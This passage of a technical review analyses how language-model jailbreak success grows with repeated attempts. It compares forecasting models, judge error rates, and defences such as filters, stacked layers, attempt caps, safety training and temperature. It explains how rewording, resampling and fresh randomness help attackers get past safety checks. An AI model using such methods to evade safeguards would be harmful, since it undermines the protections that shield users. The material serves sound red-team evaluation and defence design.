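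Most of these tests used the probability that the model would write one specific sentence as a stand-in for harm, because the researchers could compute it without sampling. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled real responses and looked for a telltale keyword. In three cases out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would pass 50%. Each forecast line is based on only ten points, so one unusual prompt in the test can tilt it. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and an attacker who learns from failures will break that assumption.

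Sampling real responses is expensive because most prompts almost never work. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by steering it, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activations so that it refuses less. They then sample from the copy and weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write it:

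estimate of p = average of [probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy] × [1 if harmful, 0 if not]

Suppose half of the copy's responses are harmful and the original was 5,000 times less likely than the copy to write each of them. The estimate of p is then one in 10,000. At that rate, a tester who drew 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of seeing a success.

The copy has to stay close to the original, or a few heavily weighted responses will dominate the average. Angell and colleagues therefore tune the strength of the steering, blend the two models' probabilities and switch to the original after the first part of the answer. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Providers can use the method on their own models, but it requires the model's weights, so outside testers with only an API account can't use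 it.

In the brute-force runs behind this comparison, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 plainly worded harmful questions when they always chose the most likely token. After 10,000 random samples per question, the share was 74% for Llama and 64% for Qwen. For Olmo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, it rose from 0.3% to 18%.

An accurate estimate of the probability of a harmful answer to one wording of a question can still produce a misleading forecast. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each question 25 times, without trying to jailbreak the target. For one question to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful paraphrase. An attacker who varies the text samples from all of those wordings, so a forecast has to average over them too.

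### Does the curve keep its shape?

Every forecast from 100 attempts to 10,000 depends on what the curve does in between, and two papers from 2026 dispute that it follows a power law throughout. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, sampled models repeatedly with and without machine-optimised attack text added to each request. Without it, the failure share fell as a power law. With it, weaker models followed a curve with an extra exponential factor:

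1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

Here ν corresponds to the exponent b, and μ depends on the hardest requests. If some requests have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues. If the attack raises even the hardest request to some minimum success rate, μ is roughly equal to that minimum. Llama 3.2 3B showed the exponential bend under attack, while a stronger model, listed in the paper as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law.

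A short test could easily miss such a bend. With a minimum success rate of 0.1%, the extra factor is 0.90 at 100 attempts, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.00005 at 10,000. A tester who stopped at 100 attempts would see the curve lowered by only 10% and might attribute that to noise, although almost no request would survive 10,000 attempts.

Biroli gives a different account. In this model each request has an effective barrier, equal to −log p, so a success rate of 1% is a barrier of 4.6 and a rate of 0.01% is a barrier of 9.2. The barriers follow a bell curve with mean μ_E and spread σ_E, which makes the success rates log-normal. Writing ξ for a standard bell-curve variable, the failure share is

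1 − ASR@N ≈ average over ξ of exp(−N × e^(−μ_E − σ_E ξ))

After N attempts, the surviving requests are mostly those with barriers above log N. As N grows, that threshold moves further out along the bell curve, where the number of requests falls off faster. The slope therefore steepens, and at very large N the exponent grows roughly as log N divided by σ_E². The Beta distribution has a heavier tail of hard requests, which keeps its exponent fixed.

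Biroli measured the slope on Qwen2.5 7B with 400 requests from AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests. The two judges were the HarmBench classifier and Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM.

| Attempts per request | Local exponent, HarmBench classifier | Local exponent, Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
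| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

Someone who measured a slope of 0.24 at 100 attempts and ignored the drift would expect 44% of the surviving requests to last until 3,000 attempts, but the measured slopes in the HarmBench column imply only about 22%. The drift may also explain why SABER's forecasts tended to be too low, though Feng and colleagues did not test this.

Biroli then fitted the model on 100 variations of each request and compared its predictions with a separate run of 10,000. The table shows by what factor each forecast of the failure share was typically off between 100 and 10,000 attempts.

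| Model | Responses counted as harmful | Biroli's model | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | flagged by Granite | 1.22 | 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | flagged by HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | flagged by both | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | flagged by Granite | 1.23 | 1.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | flagged by HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | flagged by both | 1.05 | 1.40 |

A plain power law was off by factors of 1.4 to 20. The log-normal model was the most accurate in every comparison, including one where Biroli fitted it on half of the requests and predicted the other half. But the Beta forecasts were typically within a factor of two even this far out, which is good enough for many decisions. For example, a developer can use either the log-normal or the Beta model to tell whether 5% or 50% of requests will survive 10,000 attempts.

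Biroli drew 300 responses for each of the 100 variations, so the fit used 30,000 responses per request to predict the result of 10,000 attempts. The comparison supports the shape of the curve, but it does not show that 100 single attempts would estimate the curve as accurately.

Biroli attributes the exponential bend to the finite test set, whose hardest request eventually dominates the failure share. To check this, Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the common curve until its own hardest request dominated, which happened later in larger subsets. If the attack had some minimum success rate on every possible request, enlarging the set would eventually stop delaying the bend.

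This shows that a finite set can produce the bend by itself. It does not refute Halder and colleagues, because Biroli's framework covers only random variations and explicitly excludes GCG and AutoDAN, the two methods they used in their strong attacks to optimise text against a model. Both accounts agree that extrapolating from a fixed exponent measured over the first attempts overestimates how many requests remain unbroken at large N. The exception is a system on which some requests have a success rate of exactly zero, because the curve then flattens.

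Biroli's experiments also cover only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and they reach 10,000 attempts only for the two Qwen models in the table. Most of the data come from one set of requests, although a smaller run on 200 HarmBench requests gave similar results. The main attack adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which a customer of a commercial API cannot do. Biroli found the same general structure with random changes to the text, but tested this on only 100 requests and one model.

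### When the judge makes the mistake

A judge that grades thousands of responses per request also gets thousands of chances to be wrong. If it catches a share t of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures, the success rate that the tester measures is

measured p = t × p + f × (1 − p)

Missed successes do limited damage. If the judge catches only half of them on every request, each measured rate halves, and the curve keeps the same exponent but takes twice as many attempts to reach the same level. False positives do more harm, because no measured rate can fall below the judge's false positive rate, f. If f is 0.1%, an unbreakable request is more likely than not to show an apparent success within about 700 attempts. To keep that chance under 5% at 10,000 attempts, f would have to be below about one in 200,000. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate would take 600,000 harmless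 responses without a single false flag.

Real judges are far less accurate than this. For the human audit, Biroli labelled 500 of the Qwen2.5 3B responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. The HarmBench classifier's flags were right 79% of the time, compared with 14% for Granite's, but it still made about six false flags in every 10,000 responses. If those false flags were spread evenly over the requests, the classifier would report a false success on about 45% of unbreakable requests within 1,000 attempts.

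The errors were worse on the hardest requests. Biroli could classify 97 of the responses to the 20 hardest requests that had been flagged by Granite alone, and two were harmful. Under Granite's labels, the exponential bend in this model's curve began at about 110 attempts. Under the HarmBench classifier's labels, the bend had not begun by 10,000 attempts, and the fitted curve puts it near 20,000. The early bend therefore came largely from Granite's false flags, which gave every request a minimum success rate.

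Judges also miss harmful responses. Of 96 labelled responses that both judges had passed, three were harmful. The sample is small, but if that rate held for all 3.8 million responses the judges passed, out of 4 million in the run, they missed about four times as many harmful responses as they caught.

The measured success rate also depended on the judge when Nguyen and colleagues repeated unaltered requests 100 times each. With one response per request, the rate was zero under all three of their judges. With 100, it was 100% under a check for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under a language model with scoring criteria. An informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%. Some of the responses that passed the weaker checks were incoherent text containing words from the request. Even by the strictest measures, repetition alone raised the success rate from zero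 to between 40% and 50%.

One remedy is to have a person read the responses that the judge flags, and to continue the attack on a request until that person confirms a success or the budget runs out. This removes false positives without anyone having to read the millions of refusals. It does not catch successes that the judge missed, which need a separate check on a random sample of the responses it did not flag.

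### What an evaluation should publish

A single ASR figure is of little use for forecasting, even with the number of attempts. It is most useful to add the number of attempts and successes for each request, so that anyone can fit a Beta or log-normal model and compare the two. For requests with no successes, the evaluation should give the upper bound of 3/n on p, the chance of success per attempt. For example, 200 attempts without a success support the claim that p is below 1.5%, but not the stronger claim that the model refuses the request.

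Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the definition of success and any score threshold, the stopping rule, the exact version of the judge, and a curve of success against the number of attempts. They also want a matched baseline. If an attack gets 100 attempts per request, the tester should also send the unaltered request 100 times, because otherwise the tester can't distinguish the gain from the attack from the gain from repetition. Evaluations should go beyond this list and report the judge's error rates, measured against human reviewers, with separate figures for the hardest requests.

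Any forecast should come with an uncertainty interval and a test of the forecasting method. A developer with 1,000 attempts per request can fit the forecasting model to the first 10 and check how well it predicts the result at 1,000, which is the same hundredfold extrapolation as from 100 to 10,000. The curve may still bend beyond 1,000 attempts, but if the method fails within the measured range, there is no reason to trust it outside that range.

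## What would it take for a defence to change the exponent?

Providers often describe a defence by the share of attempts it stops, but two defences that stop the same share can perform very differently over thousands of attempts, depending on which requests the remaining successes fall on. Under a power law, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is about A × N^(−b). A defence can raise the offset A, lower the exponent b, make some requests unbreakable, or keep the attacker from reaching a large N.

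*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) draws a similar distinction for a different attack, which fills one long prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers. The attack's effectiveness follows a power law in the number of examples. The paper argues that changing only the constant would delay the attack, and that a lasting defence would bring the exponent close to zero. With repeated attempts, the exponent instead comes from how success rates vary between requests, so the effect of each defence has to be derived separately.

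The derivations and worked figures below are original unless a source is named. They all use Feng and colleagues' simulated set of requests, whose success rates follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4. With no added defence, the ASR is 9% after one attempt, 89% after 1,000 and 98% after 100,000, and the exponent is 0.4.

### Filters that slide the curve sideways

Suppose a filter misses a share m of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and each miss is independent of the others. Every request's success rate falls from p to mp, so the failure share becomes

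∫ (1 − mp)^N f(p) dp

For small p, (1 − mp)^N is close to e^(−mNp), which is the undefended expression with mN in place of N. In other words, the filter lets through about mN of the attacker's N attempts, and those have the same chance of success as if the filter did not exist. At large N the failure share is therefore

A × (mN)^(−b) = (A × m^(−b)) × N^(−b)

The offset rises, the exponent stays the same, and the attacker needs 1/m times as many attempts to reach any given ASR.

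A filter that misses 1% of attacks cuts the example's ASR at 1,000 attempts from 89% to about 40%, roughly the undefended system's ASR after ten attempts. After 100,000 attempts, the ASR is back at 89%. Schaeffer and colleagues derive a special case of the same rule, in which success rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The exponent is then 1 whatever the maximum is, so dividing every rate by 100 does not change it.

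A filter can shift the curve without changing its shape even if the curve isn't a power law. In Biroli's model, the exponent drifts upwards as attempts accumulate. A filter that misses 1% of attacks on every request adds 4.6 to each request's barrier, −log p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The spread of the barriers doesn't change, so the curve keeps its shape, but each point on it takes a hundred times as many attempts to reach.

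This can mislead a tester who measures slopes over a fixed range of attempts. In the worked example, the failure share between 100 and 1,000 attempts falls with an exponent of 0.39 without the filter and 0.18 with it. The exponent appears to halve only because the filtered system is on an earlier, flatter part of the same curve. Between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts, its slope is also 0.39. Comparing two systems at the same ASR, instead of at the same number of attempts, avoids the mistake. Fitting −log(ASR@N) also avoids it in this example, because its slope between 100 and 1,000 attempts is about 0.44 with or without the filter.

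### Requests that never break

A defence may stop some requests every time, whatever the wording and however often the attacker tries. If it does this for a share s of the set, chosen without regard to difficulty, and F(N) is the undefended failure share, the new failure share is

s + (1 − s) × F(N)

As N grows, F(N) shrinks towards zero but s does not, so the ASR has a ceiling of 1 − s. A permanent block on half of the example's requests gives an ASR of 45% after 1,000 attempts and 49% after 100,000. The block looks slightly worse than the 1% filter at 1,000 attempts and far better at 100,000.

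The effect also depends on which half of the requests the defence blocks. If it blocks the hardest half, the ASR on a single attempt falls only from 9.1% to 8.6%, and it reaches the 50% ceiling well before 1,000 attempts. If it blocks the easiest half, the ASR is 0.5% on a single attempt, 39% after 1,000 attempts and 48% after 100,000. The ceiling is the same in both cases, but blocking the easiest requests also delays the attacker.

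A run of failed attacks cannot confirm that a defence blocks a request permanently. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Depth, Not Breadth* when they tested SAGE, a defence that instructs a model to assess each request for harm before answering it. They fitted a model in which some requests had a success rate of exactly zero and the success rates of the rest followed a Beta distribution. On Llama 3.1 8B, the fit implied an attack success rate (ASR) of 55% after 100 attempts, but they had measured 67%. Attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests and only rarely for many others, and a single Beta distribution could not describe both groups. They therefore drew no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts, including whether the ASR would level off.

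### Stricter where success is already rare

To lower the exponent, a defence has to reduce small success rates by a larger factor than big ones. The simplest example turns p into p². The defended rate is below a small threshold t whenever p is below the square root of t. The share of requests with p below a threshold is proportional to that threshold raised to the power b, so the share with a defended rate below t is proportional to

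(t^(1/2))^b = t^(b/2)

The exponent halves, from 0.4 to 0.2 in the example. In general, raising success rates to the power k divides the exponent by k.

Squaring is stricter than the 1% filter only for requests with a success rate below 1%. At 1%, both defences reduce the rate to 0.01%. The filter is ten times as strict on an easier request with a 10% rate, while squaring is ten times as strict on a harder one with a 0.1% rate. Attackers who make many attempts have already broken the easy requests, so at large N only the harder ones matter.

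A provider could try to square the attacker's success rate by having the model answer each prompt twice and releasing an answer only if neither response is a refusal. Whether this works depends on why attempts usually fail. If every wording of a request succeeds once in 10,000 tries, both answers will be harmful only once in 100 million. But if one wording in 10,000 succeeds every time, the second answer will always be harmful when the first is, and the success rate will stay at one in 10,000.

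Real requests seem closer to the second case. In the best-of-N study, a text that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time, though this was far more often than a fresh attempt worked. At that rate, asking for a second answer would reduce p to about 0.3p. Like an ordinary filter, this would make the attacker need about three times as many attempts, but it would also double the provider's computing bill. The exponent would fall only if the chance of a second success were lower on harder requests, and the 30% average does not show whether it is.

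### Stacking two layers

Now put two layers in series, such as a model and a classifier, with pass rates p₁ and p₂ and exponents b₁ and b₂. Assume that a request which is hard to get past one layer is no more likely than any other to be hard to get past the other. An attempt succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂. For a given p₂, this product is below a small threshold t when p₁ is below t/p₂, and the share of requests for which that holds is about c × (t/p₂)^(b₁), for some constant c. Averaging over p₂ gives

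share of requests below t ≈ c × t^(b₁) × average of p₂^(−b₁)

The last average is finite when b₂ is larger than b₁, and the stack then has exponent b₁. If b₁ is larger, swapping the layers in the same argument gives an exponent of b₂. The stack therefore has the smaller of the two exponents, and the other layer affects only the offset. If the exponents are equal, the failure share gains a factor of log N, so it falls slightly more slowly.

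For example, suppose a developer adds a classifier whose miss rate varies so widely across requests that the share of requests with a miss rate below r is r^0.2. Half of the requests then have a miss rate below about 3%, although the average is 17%. The stack has an exponent of 0.2, and its ASR is 48% after 1,000 attempts and 77% after 100,000. With a classifier that misses 17% of attempts on every request, the ASR would be 78% and 97%. Both classifiers give an ASR of 1.5% on a single attempt, so measuring only the average miss rate cannot distinguish them.

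The result changes if the same requests are hard to get past both layers. Suppose each layer, tested alone, has the example's Beta distribution. If a request's difficulty at one layer is unrelated to its difficulty at the other, a single attempt succeeds 0.8% of the time. If the difficulties match exactly, a request that gets past one layer with probability p gets past both with probability p². A single attempt then succeeds 2.4% of the time, because requests that easily get past one layer also easily get past the other. But requests that are hard to get past one layer are also hard to get past the other, so the matched layers become the stronger defence after about 5,000 attempts. By 100,000 attempts, the ASR is 83% for the matched layers and 87% for the unrelated ones.

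Permanent blocks, by contrast, stop more requests when the layers choose independently. Two layers that each permanently block half of the requests leave a ceiling on attack success of 50% if they block the same half, and 25% if they choose independently.

The rule about the smaller exponent relies on success rates having a power-law tail. In Biroli's model, the layers' barriers add up, and their variances do too if the barriers are independent. Since the local exponent at very large N is roughly log N divided by the total variance, adding a second layer whose barrier varies between requests lowers the exponent below what either layer would give alone. The power-law rule may therefore understate the value of stacking layers.

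### A cap on attempts

A provider can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. This doesn't change any request's success rate per attempt, so the curve stays the same, but the attacker stops part-way along it. A cap of 100 attempts per request holds the example's ASR at 74%. The protection lasts only while the cap holds, and an attacker who evades it and makes 1,000 attempts raises the ASR to 89%.

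The table compares the defences on the worked example. The last two columns give the number of attempts per request needed to reach an ASR of 89% and each defence's effect on the curve.

| Defence | ASR@1 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@100,000 | Attempts for 89% | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 89% | 98% | 1,000 | Exponent 0.4 |
| Filter missing 1%, independently each time | 0.09% | 40% | 89% | 100,000 | Exponent 0.4, higher offset |
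| Permanent block on a random half | 4.5% | 45% | 49% | Impossible | Ceiling of 50% |
| Success rates squared | 2.4% | 57% | 83% | 1.2 million | Exponent 0.2 |
| Second layer with exponent 0.2 | 1.5% | 48% | 77% | 6 million | Exponent 0.2 |
| Cap of 100 attempts | 9% | 74%, stopped at 100 | 74%, stopped at 100 | Impossible under the cap | Exponent 0.4, cut short |

The filter is the best of these on a single attempt and the worst, apart from no defence at all, after 100,000.

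### Why fresh randomness helps the attacker

The 1% filter in the table has an independent 1% chance of missing each attempt, even when the request is the same. A filter that also missed 1% but always gave the same result for the same request would permanently block 99% of requests and never block the rest. Its ASR would also be 0.09% on a single attempt, but after 1,000 attempts it would be 0.9%, compared with 40% for the filter with independent errors, and it could never exceed 1%.

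Most real filters lie between these extremes, with miss rates that vary from request to request. For a request with success rate p and miss rate r, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − rp)^N. Plotted against r, this chance curves upwards when N is above 1, so its average over uneven miss rates is always higher than its value at the average miss rate. So among filters with the same average miss rate, the one with the same miss rate on every request is the worst at every N above 1. This assumes that miss rates are unrelated to how hard the requests already are.

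*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem on image classifiers defended by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on what it shows. If the vote is right with probability q and the noise is fresh each time, the chance of being right N times in a row is q^N. Lucas and colleagues also built a version that reuses the same noise, so resubmitting an image always gives the same answer. Its accuracy stayed level however often the attacker resubmitted, while the random version's accuracy fell, even with 100 noisy copies per vote.

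The same thing can happen when a language model checks itself. SAGE has the model assess a request and answer it in a single response, so each attempt samples a new safety verdict along with a new answer. Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using one fixed, disguised prompt for each of 100 requests and sending each prompt 100 times. SAGE stopped 99.8% of the attempts, but 12 requests got through at least once. LlamaGuard 3, a separate classifier that screens the input, stopped only 95.6% of the attempts, but 10 requests got through at least once.

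Those percentages imply that about 20 attempts succeeded against SAGE, spread over 12 requests, and about 440 succeeded against the classifier, spread over 10. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the two defences, because in a related set of runs, repeating the SAGE test on Gemma with a new random seed and different hardware changed the number of broken requests from 15 to 8. But the classifier let through about twenty times as many harmful answers as SAGE, even though no more requests were broken.

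Zhang and colleagues tested how much the fresh verdicts mattered by lowering the model's temperature from 1 to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from both the verdict and the answer. They compared SAGE with SelfDefend, which asks a similar question of a separate model that always runs at temperature 0.

| Model | Requests broken, no defence | Requests broken, SAGE | Requests broken, SelfDefend |
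|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

On the three smaller models, removing randomness helped SAGE far more than it helped the undefended model or SelfDefend. On the 70B model it also helped SAGE more than SelfDefend, but the difference was within the margin of error. Temperature changes how a model answers as well as how much its answers vary, and the comparison with the undefended model corrects only roughly for the first effect. Zhang and colleagues recommend screening with a separate, deterministic call, but they did not measure the extra delay, the cost or how many harmless requests it would refuse.

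A deterministic classifier gives the same verdict on the same text, but an attacker can change the text. When the wording varied between attempts, the number of requests on which LlamaGuard failed to protect Llama 3.1 8B rose from 13 to 57. The classifier's errors will repeat in a way that helps the defender only if its verdict depends on what the attacker wants and hardly at all on the wording.

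Fixed verdicts also have drawbacks. A prompt that gets through once gets through every time, so the attacker can reuse or share it. Removing randomness can also weaken a defence against an attacker who has full access to the system and optimises the input against it. Lucas and colleagues made three image defences deterministic, and the accuracy of one under such an attack dropped from 88% to 67%, although alternating between just three fixed noise patterns restored it. Fixed verdicts also don't help against an attacker who tries many different requests once each and accepts any success, because that attacker's chances depend on the average miss rate.

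### Is the exponent the right target?

Lowering the exponent gives protection that grows with the attacker's budget. The 1% filter always multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by 100, whereas halving the exponent roughly squares it. Reaching an ASR of 96% takes 10,000 attempts per request on the undefended example, a million against the filter and about 120 million when success rates are squared. This growth is useful because a provider rarely knows how large an attacker's budget is, and falling prices can offset any fixed increase in the attempts needed.

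However, a smaller exponent can come with more easy successes. Biroli points out that a wide spread of barriers makes a model safer at large N but weaker at small N, since it combines a few extremely hard requests with some very easy ones. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B have similar average barriers (2.75 and 3.03), but the spread is 1.89 for Llama and only 0.69 for Gemma. If the barriers follow the fitted bell curves exactly, about 21% of requests to Llama have a success rate above 30%, compared with 0.4% for Gemma. About 16% of requests to Llama have a success rate below 1%, compared with 1% for Gemma. These figures don't show which model is safer overall, because Biroli set the strength of the attack separately for each model.

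Squaring the success rates has the same drawback. It cuts the example's single-attempt ASR by a factor of four, while the 1% filter cuts it by a factor of 100. For someone who tries a long list of requests once each, the filter is by far the bigger obstacle.

For an attacker who needs one particular answer, only the success rate p on that request matters. The squaring defence is much easier to beat than the filter if p is 10%, but harder if p is 0.1%. A provider worried about a few catastrophic requests should therefore measure and reduce p on those requests, even if the exponent for the full test set doesn't change.

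A large enough offset may also be all a provider needs. If a filter missed one attempt in a million, the exponent would still be 0.4, but reaching an ASR of 89% would take a billion attempts per request instead of 1,000. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, the cost would rise from $1 to $1 million. Three filters that each miss 1% would achieve that miss rate only if their misses were independent. By the rule of three, confirming the combined rate would take three million attacks without a miss.

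Better attacks can undo either kind of protection. Hughes and colleagues cut the attempts needed against Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 22-fold by adding one reusable text to each request. If such a text made every hard request 22 times as likely to succeed, the attempts needed for an attack success rate of 89% against the 1% filter would fall from 100,000 to about 4,500. Against the defence that squares success rates, and so has the smaller exponent, the same text would make success 484 times (22 squared) as likely. The attempts needed would fall from 1.2 million to about 2,500, fewer than against the filter.

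The choice between the two also depends on whether the provider can enforce a limit on attempts. In the worked example, the 1% filter gives a lower ASR than squaring does until about 8,000 attempts per request, and a higher one after that. With an enforced cap of 100 attempts, the ASR is 8% with the filter and 36% with squaring.

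## What do safety training and sampling temperature do to the curve?

Before adding any filter, a provider can train the model to refuse more reliably, make its sampling less random, or have it reason for longer before answering. Over thousands of attempts, the effect depends on whether the change makes every request harder by about the same factor, which raises the offset, or spreads the requests further apart in difficulty, which lowers the exponent.

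### Two barriers

Biroli's explanation of the drifting exponent gives each request one effective barrier, −log p. The full model builds that barrier from two parts. If an attacker sends version a of request b, the chance of a harmful response is

p = min(1, e^(−α_b − η_ba/T))

- α_b is the fixed barrier, which belongs to the request and stays the same whatever the wording or temperature.
- η_ba is the wording barrier, which differs from one version of the request to the next.
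- T is the temperature. Because it divides the wording barrier, a higher temperature makes that barrier smaller.
- The "min" stops the probability from exceeding 1.

If a request has a fixed barrier of 2, a version with a wording barrier of 3 succeeds 0.7% of the time at temperature 1 and 0.03% of the time at temperature 0.5. A luckier version, with a wording barrier of 0.5, succeeds 8% of the time at temperature 1 and still 5% at temperature 0.5. No version can succeed more than e^(−2), or about 14%, of the time.

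Five numbers describe a model under a given attack. The fixed barrier α_b follows a bell curve across requests, with mean μ_α and spread σ_α. For each request, the wording barriers follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/β_b, so low barriers are common and high ones are rare. Across requests, log β_b also follows a bell curve, with mean μ_β and spread σ_β. The fifth number, ρ, is the correlation between α_b and log β_b.

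An attacker who sends a new version each time faces the average over wording barriers:

average p = e^(−α_b) × β_b T / (1 + β_b T)

The effective barrier, which is minus the logarithm of this average, is α_b + log(1 + 1/(β_b T)). The shape of the ASR curve depends on how much the effective barrier varies between requests. Differences between versions of the same request affect the curve only through the average.

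Biroli took the idea from the physics of glass, but some evidence from inside the models supports it. In Qwen2.5 3B, a linear readout of the model's internal state before it began its answer explained 69% of the variation in log p between versions of the same request. Biroli then adjusted the random noise in each version to move this readout by about one standard deviation. Moving it one way raised the success rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, and moving it the other way lowered the rate to 2.2%. Larger changes in random directions left the rate at about 6%. So the wording seems to determine much of the barrier before the model starts to answer.

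### What safety training changes

The cleanest comparison is between two versions of Qwen2.5 7B. The base model was trained only to predict text, while the instruct model was also trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Biroli attacked both with the same strength of noise. The table gives the fitted averages for these and three other instruct models at temperature 1. The wording column is the effective barrier minus the fixed barrier.

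| Model | Fixed barrier | Added by wording | Effective barrier | Spread of effective barrier | Typical success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 2.14 | 2.26 | 4.40 | 1.76 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instruct | 1.81 | 1.26 | 3.07 | 0.55 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.47 | 2.28 | 2.75 | 1.89 | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 2.68 | 0.35 | 3.03 | 0.69 | 4.8% |

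Safety training raised the average effective barrier of Qwen2.5 7B by 3.68, so a typical request takes about 40 times as many attempts. This increase acts like an offset. Training also made the spread of barriers more than five times as wide, which lowers the exponent at large N.

If training had raised the average barrier to 4.40 but left the spread at 0.32, only about 0.02% of requests would survive 1,000 attempts. With the wider, fitted spread, about 7% survive. But the wider spread helps attackers who can make only a few attempts. The ASR on a single attempt is about 5%, compared with 1.3% if the spread had stayed at 0.32.

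Raising μ_α alone adds the same amount to every request's barrier, while raising σ_α widens the spread between requests. Higher wording barriers partly raise the effective barriers overall and partly widen their spread. When wording barriers are small, as in the base model, only about 12% of the variation in log β_b carries through to the effective barrier. In the instruct model about 89% does, so differences in how well requests resist rewording start to shape the curve.

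This comparison covers one pair of models, and the base model's results come from only 100 requests. Biroli graded the base model only with Granite Guardian, which wrongly flags many responses as harmful. These errors make the hardest requests look easier and the spread narrower. On the 3B model, switching to the stricter HarmBench classifier raised the spread from 0.55 to 1.16, so Granite's errors may hide part of the widening.

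The other models have similar totals, but Gemma's comes almost entirely from the fixed barrier and Llama's from the wording barrier, with the Qwen models in between. At temperature 1, Gemma and Qwen2.5 3B still have nearly the same curve, because their effective barriers have nearly the same average and spread. Llama has a similar average but about three times the spread, so its exponent at large N is lower. Compared with the 7B Qwen instruct model, Llama has a similar spread but an average barrier 1.65 lower, so the two curves differ mostly by an offset of a factor of about five in attempts.

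The differences in average barrier are weak evidence of which family is safer, because Biroli tuned the noise for each model to give a typical success rate between 1% and 5%. The spread also depends on the attack. On Qwen2.5 3B, doubling the strength of the noise cut the average effective barrier from 6.8 to about 3 and the spread from 1.60 to 0.54. Random changes to the text, which an ordinary API customer can make, gave a barrier of 4.27 and a spread of 1.25. A stronger attack can therefore steepen the curve as well as shift it. But the noise level does not explain the whole difference between the two Qwen instruct models. At the noise level used on the 7B model, the 3B model's spread was 0.83, less than half of the 7B model's 1.76.

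Biroli points out that Llama and Gemma also had different safety training. Meta used direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed collection of better and worse answers, while Google used reinforcement learning on answers the model wrote during training. If the method determines which barrier grows, developers could choose training that widens the spread. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Biroli leaves the effect of the training method to future work.

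### What temperature changes

Biroli attacked Qwen2.5 3B at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. Each run used the same 100 requests and the same 100 noisy versions of each, with 300 responses per version. The fixed barriers stayed about the same at every temperature, while the contribution of the wording barriers was inversely proportional to temperature, which matches the model's assumption.

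The model also makes a prediction. From a version's success rate at temperature 1, p(1), and the request's fixed barrier, its success rate at another temperature should be

p(T) = e^(−α_b × (1 − 1/T)) × p(1)^(1/T)

Biroli estimated fixed barriers from data at temperature 1 alone and used them to predict the results at the other four temperatures. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a simpler formula in which temperature scales the whole barrier. For a version that succeeds 1% of the time at temperature 1, with a fixed barrier of 1.81, the two-barrier formula predicts 0.06% at temperature 0.5, while the simpler formula predicts 0.01%. The simpler formula therefore exaggerates the benefit of lowering the temperature.

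How much a lower temperature helps depends heavily on whether the attacker varies the wording. The next table shows the chance that every attempt fails, calculated using the formula for a request whose fixed barrier is the average for Qwen2.5 3B, with a typical β_b of 0.41.

| Attack | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One random version, sent 100 times | 28% | 52% |
| One random version, sent 1,000 times | 11% | 33% |
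| A new version each time, 100 attempts | 0.8% | 6% |
| A new version each time, 1,000 attempts | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If the attacker picks one version and keeps resending it, the attacker's chance of failing every time falls as a power law with exponent β_b × T. Halving the temperature halves the exponent, from 0.41 to 0.20, which roughly squares the number of attempts needed. If the attacker changes the wording each time, average p falls by at most half, so the attacker needs at most twice as many attempts. The fitted values imply about 1.7 times as many for a typical request to Qwen2.5 3B. The spread between requests barely changes, so temperature acts as an offset for this attacker.

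The benefit depends on how much of a model's protection comes from the wording barrier. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.8 for the 7B Qwen instruct model and only 1.3 for Gemma. Biroli tested the effect of temperature only on the 3B model, so the figures for the other models are predictions.

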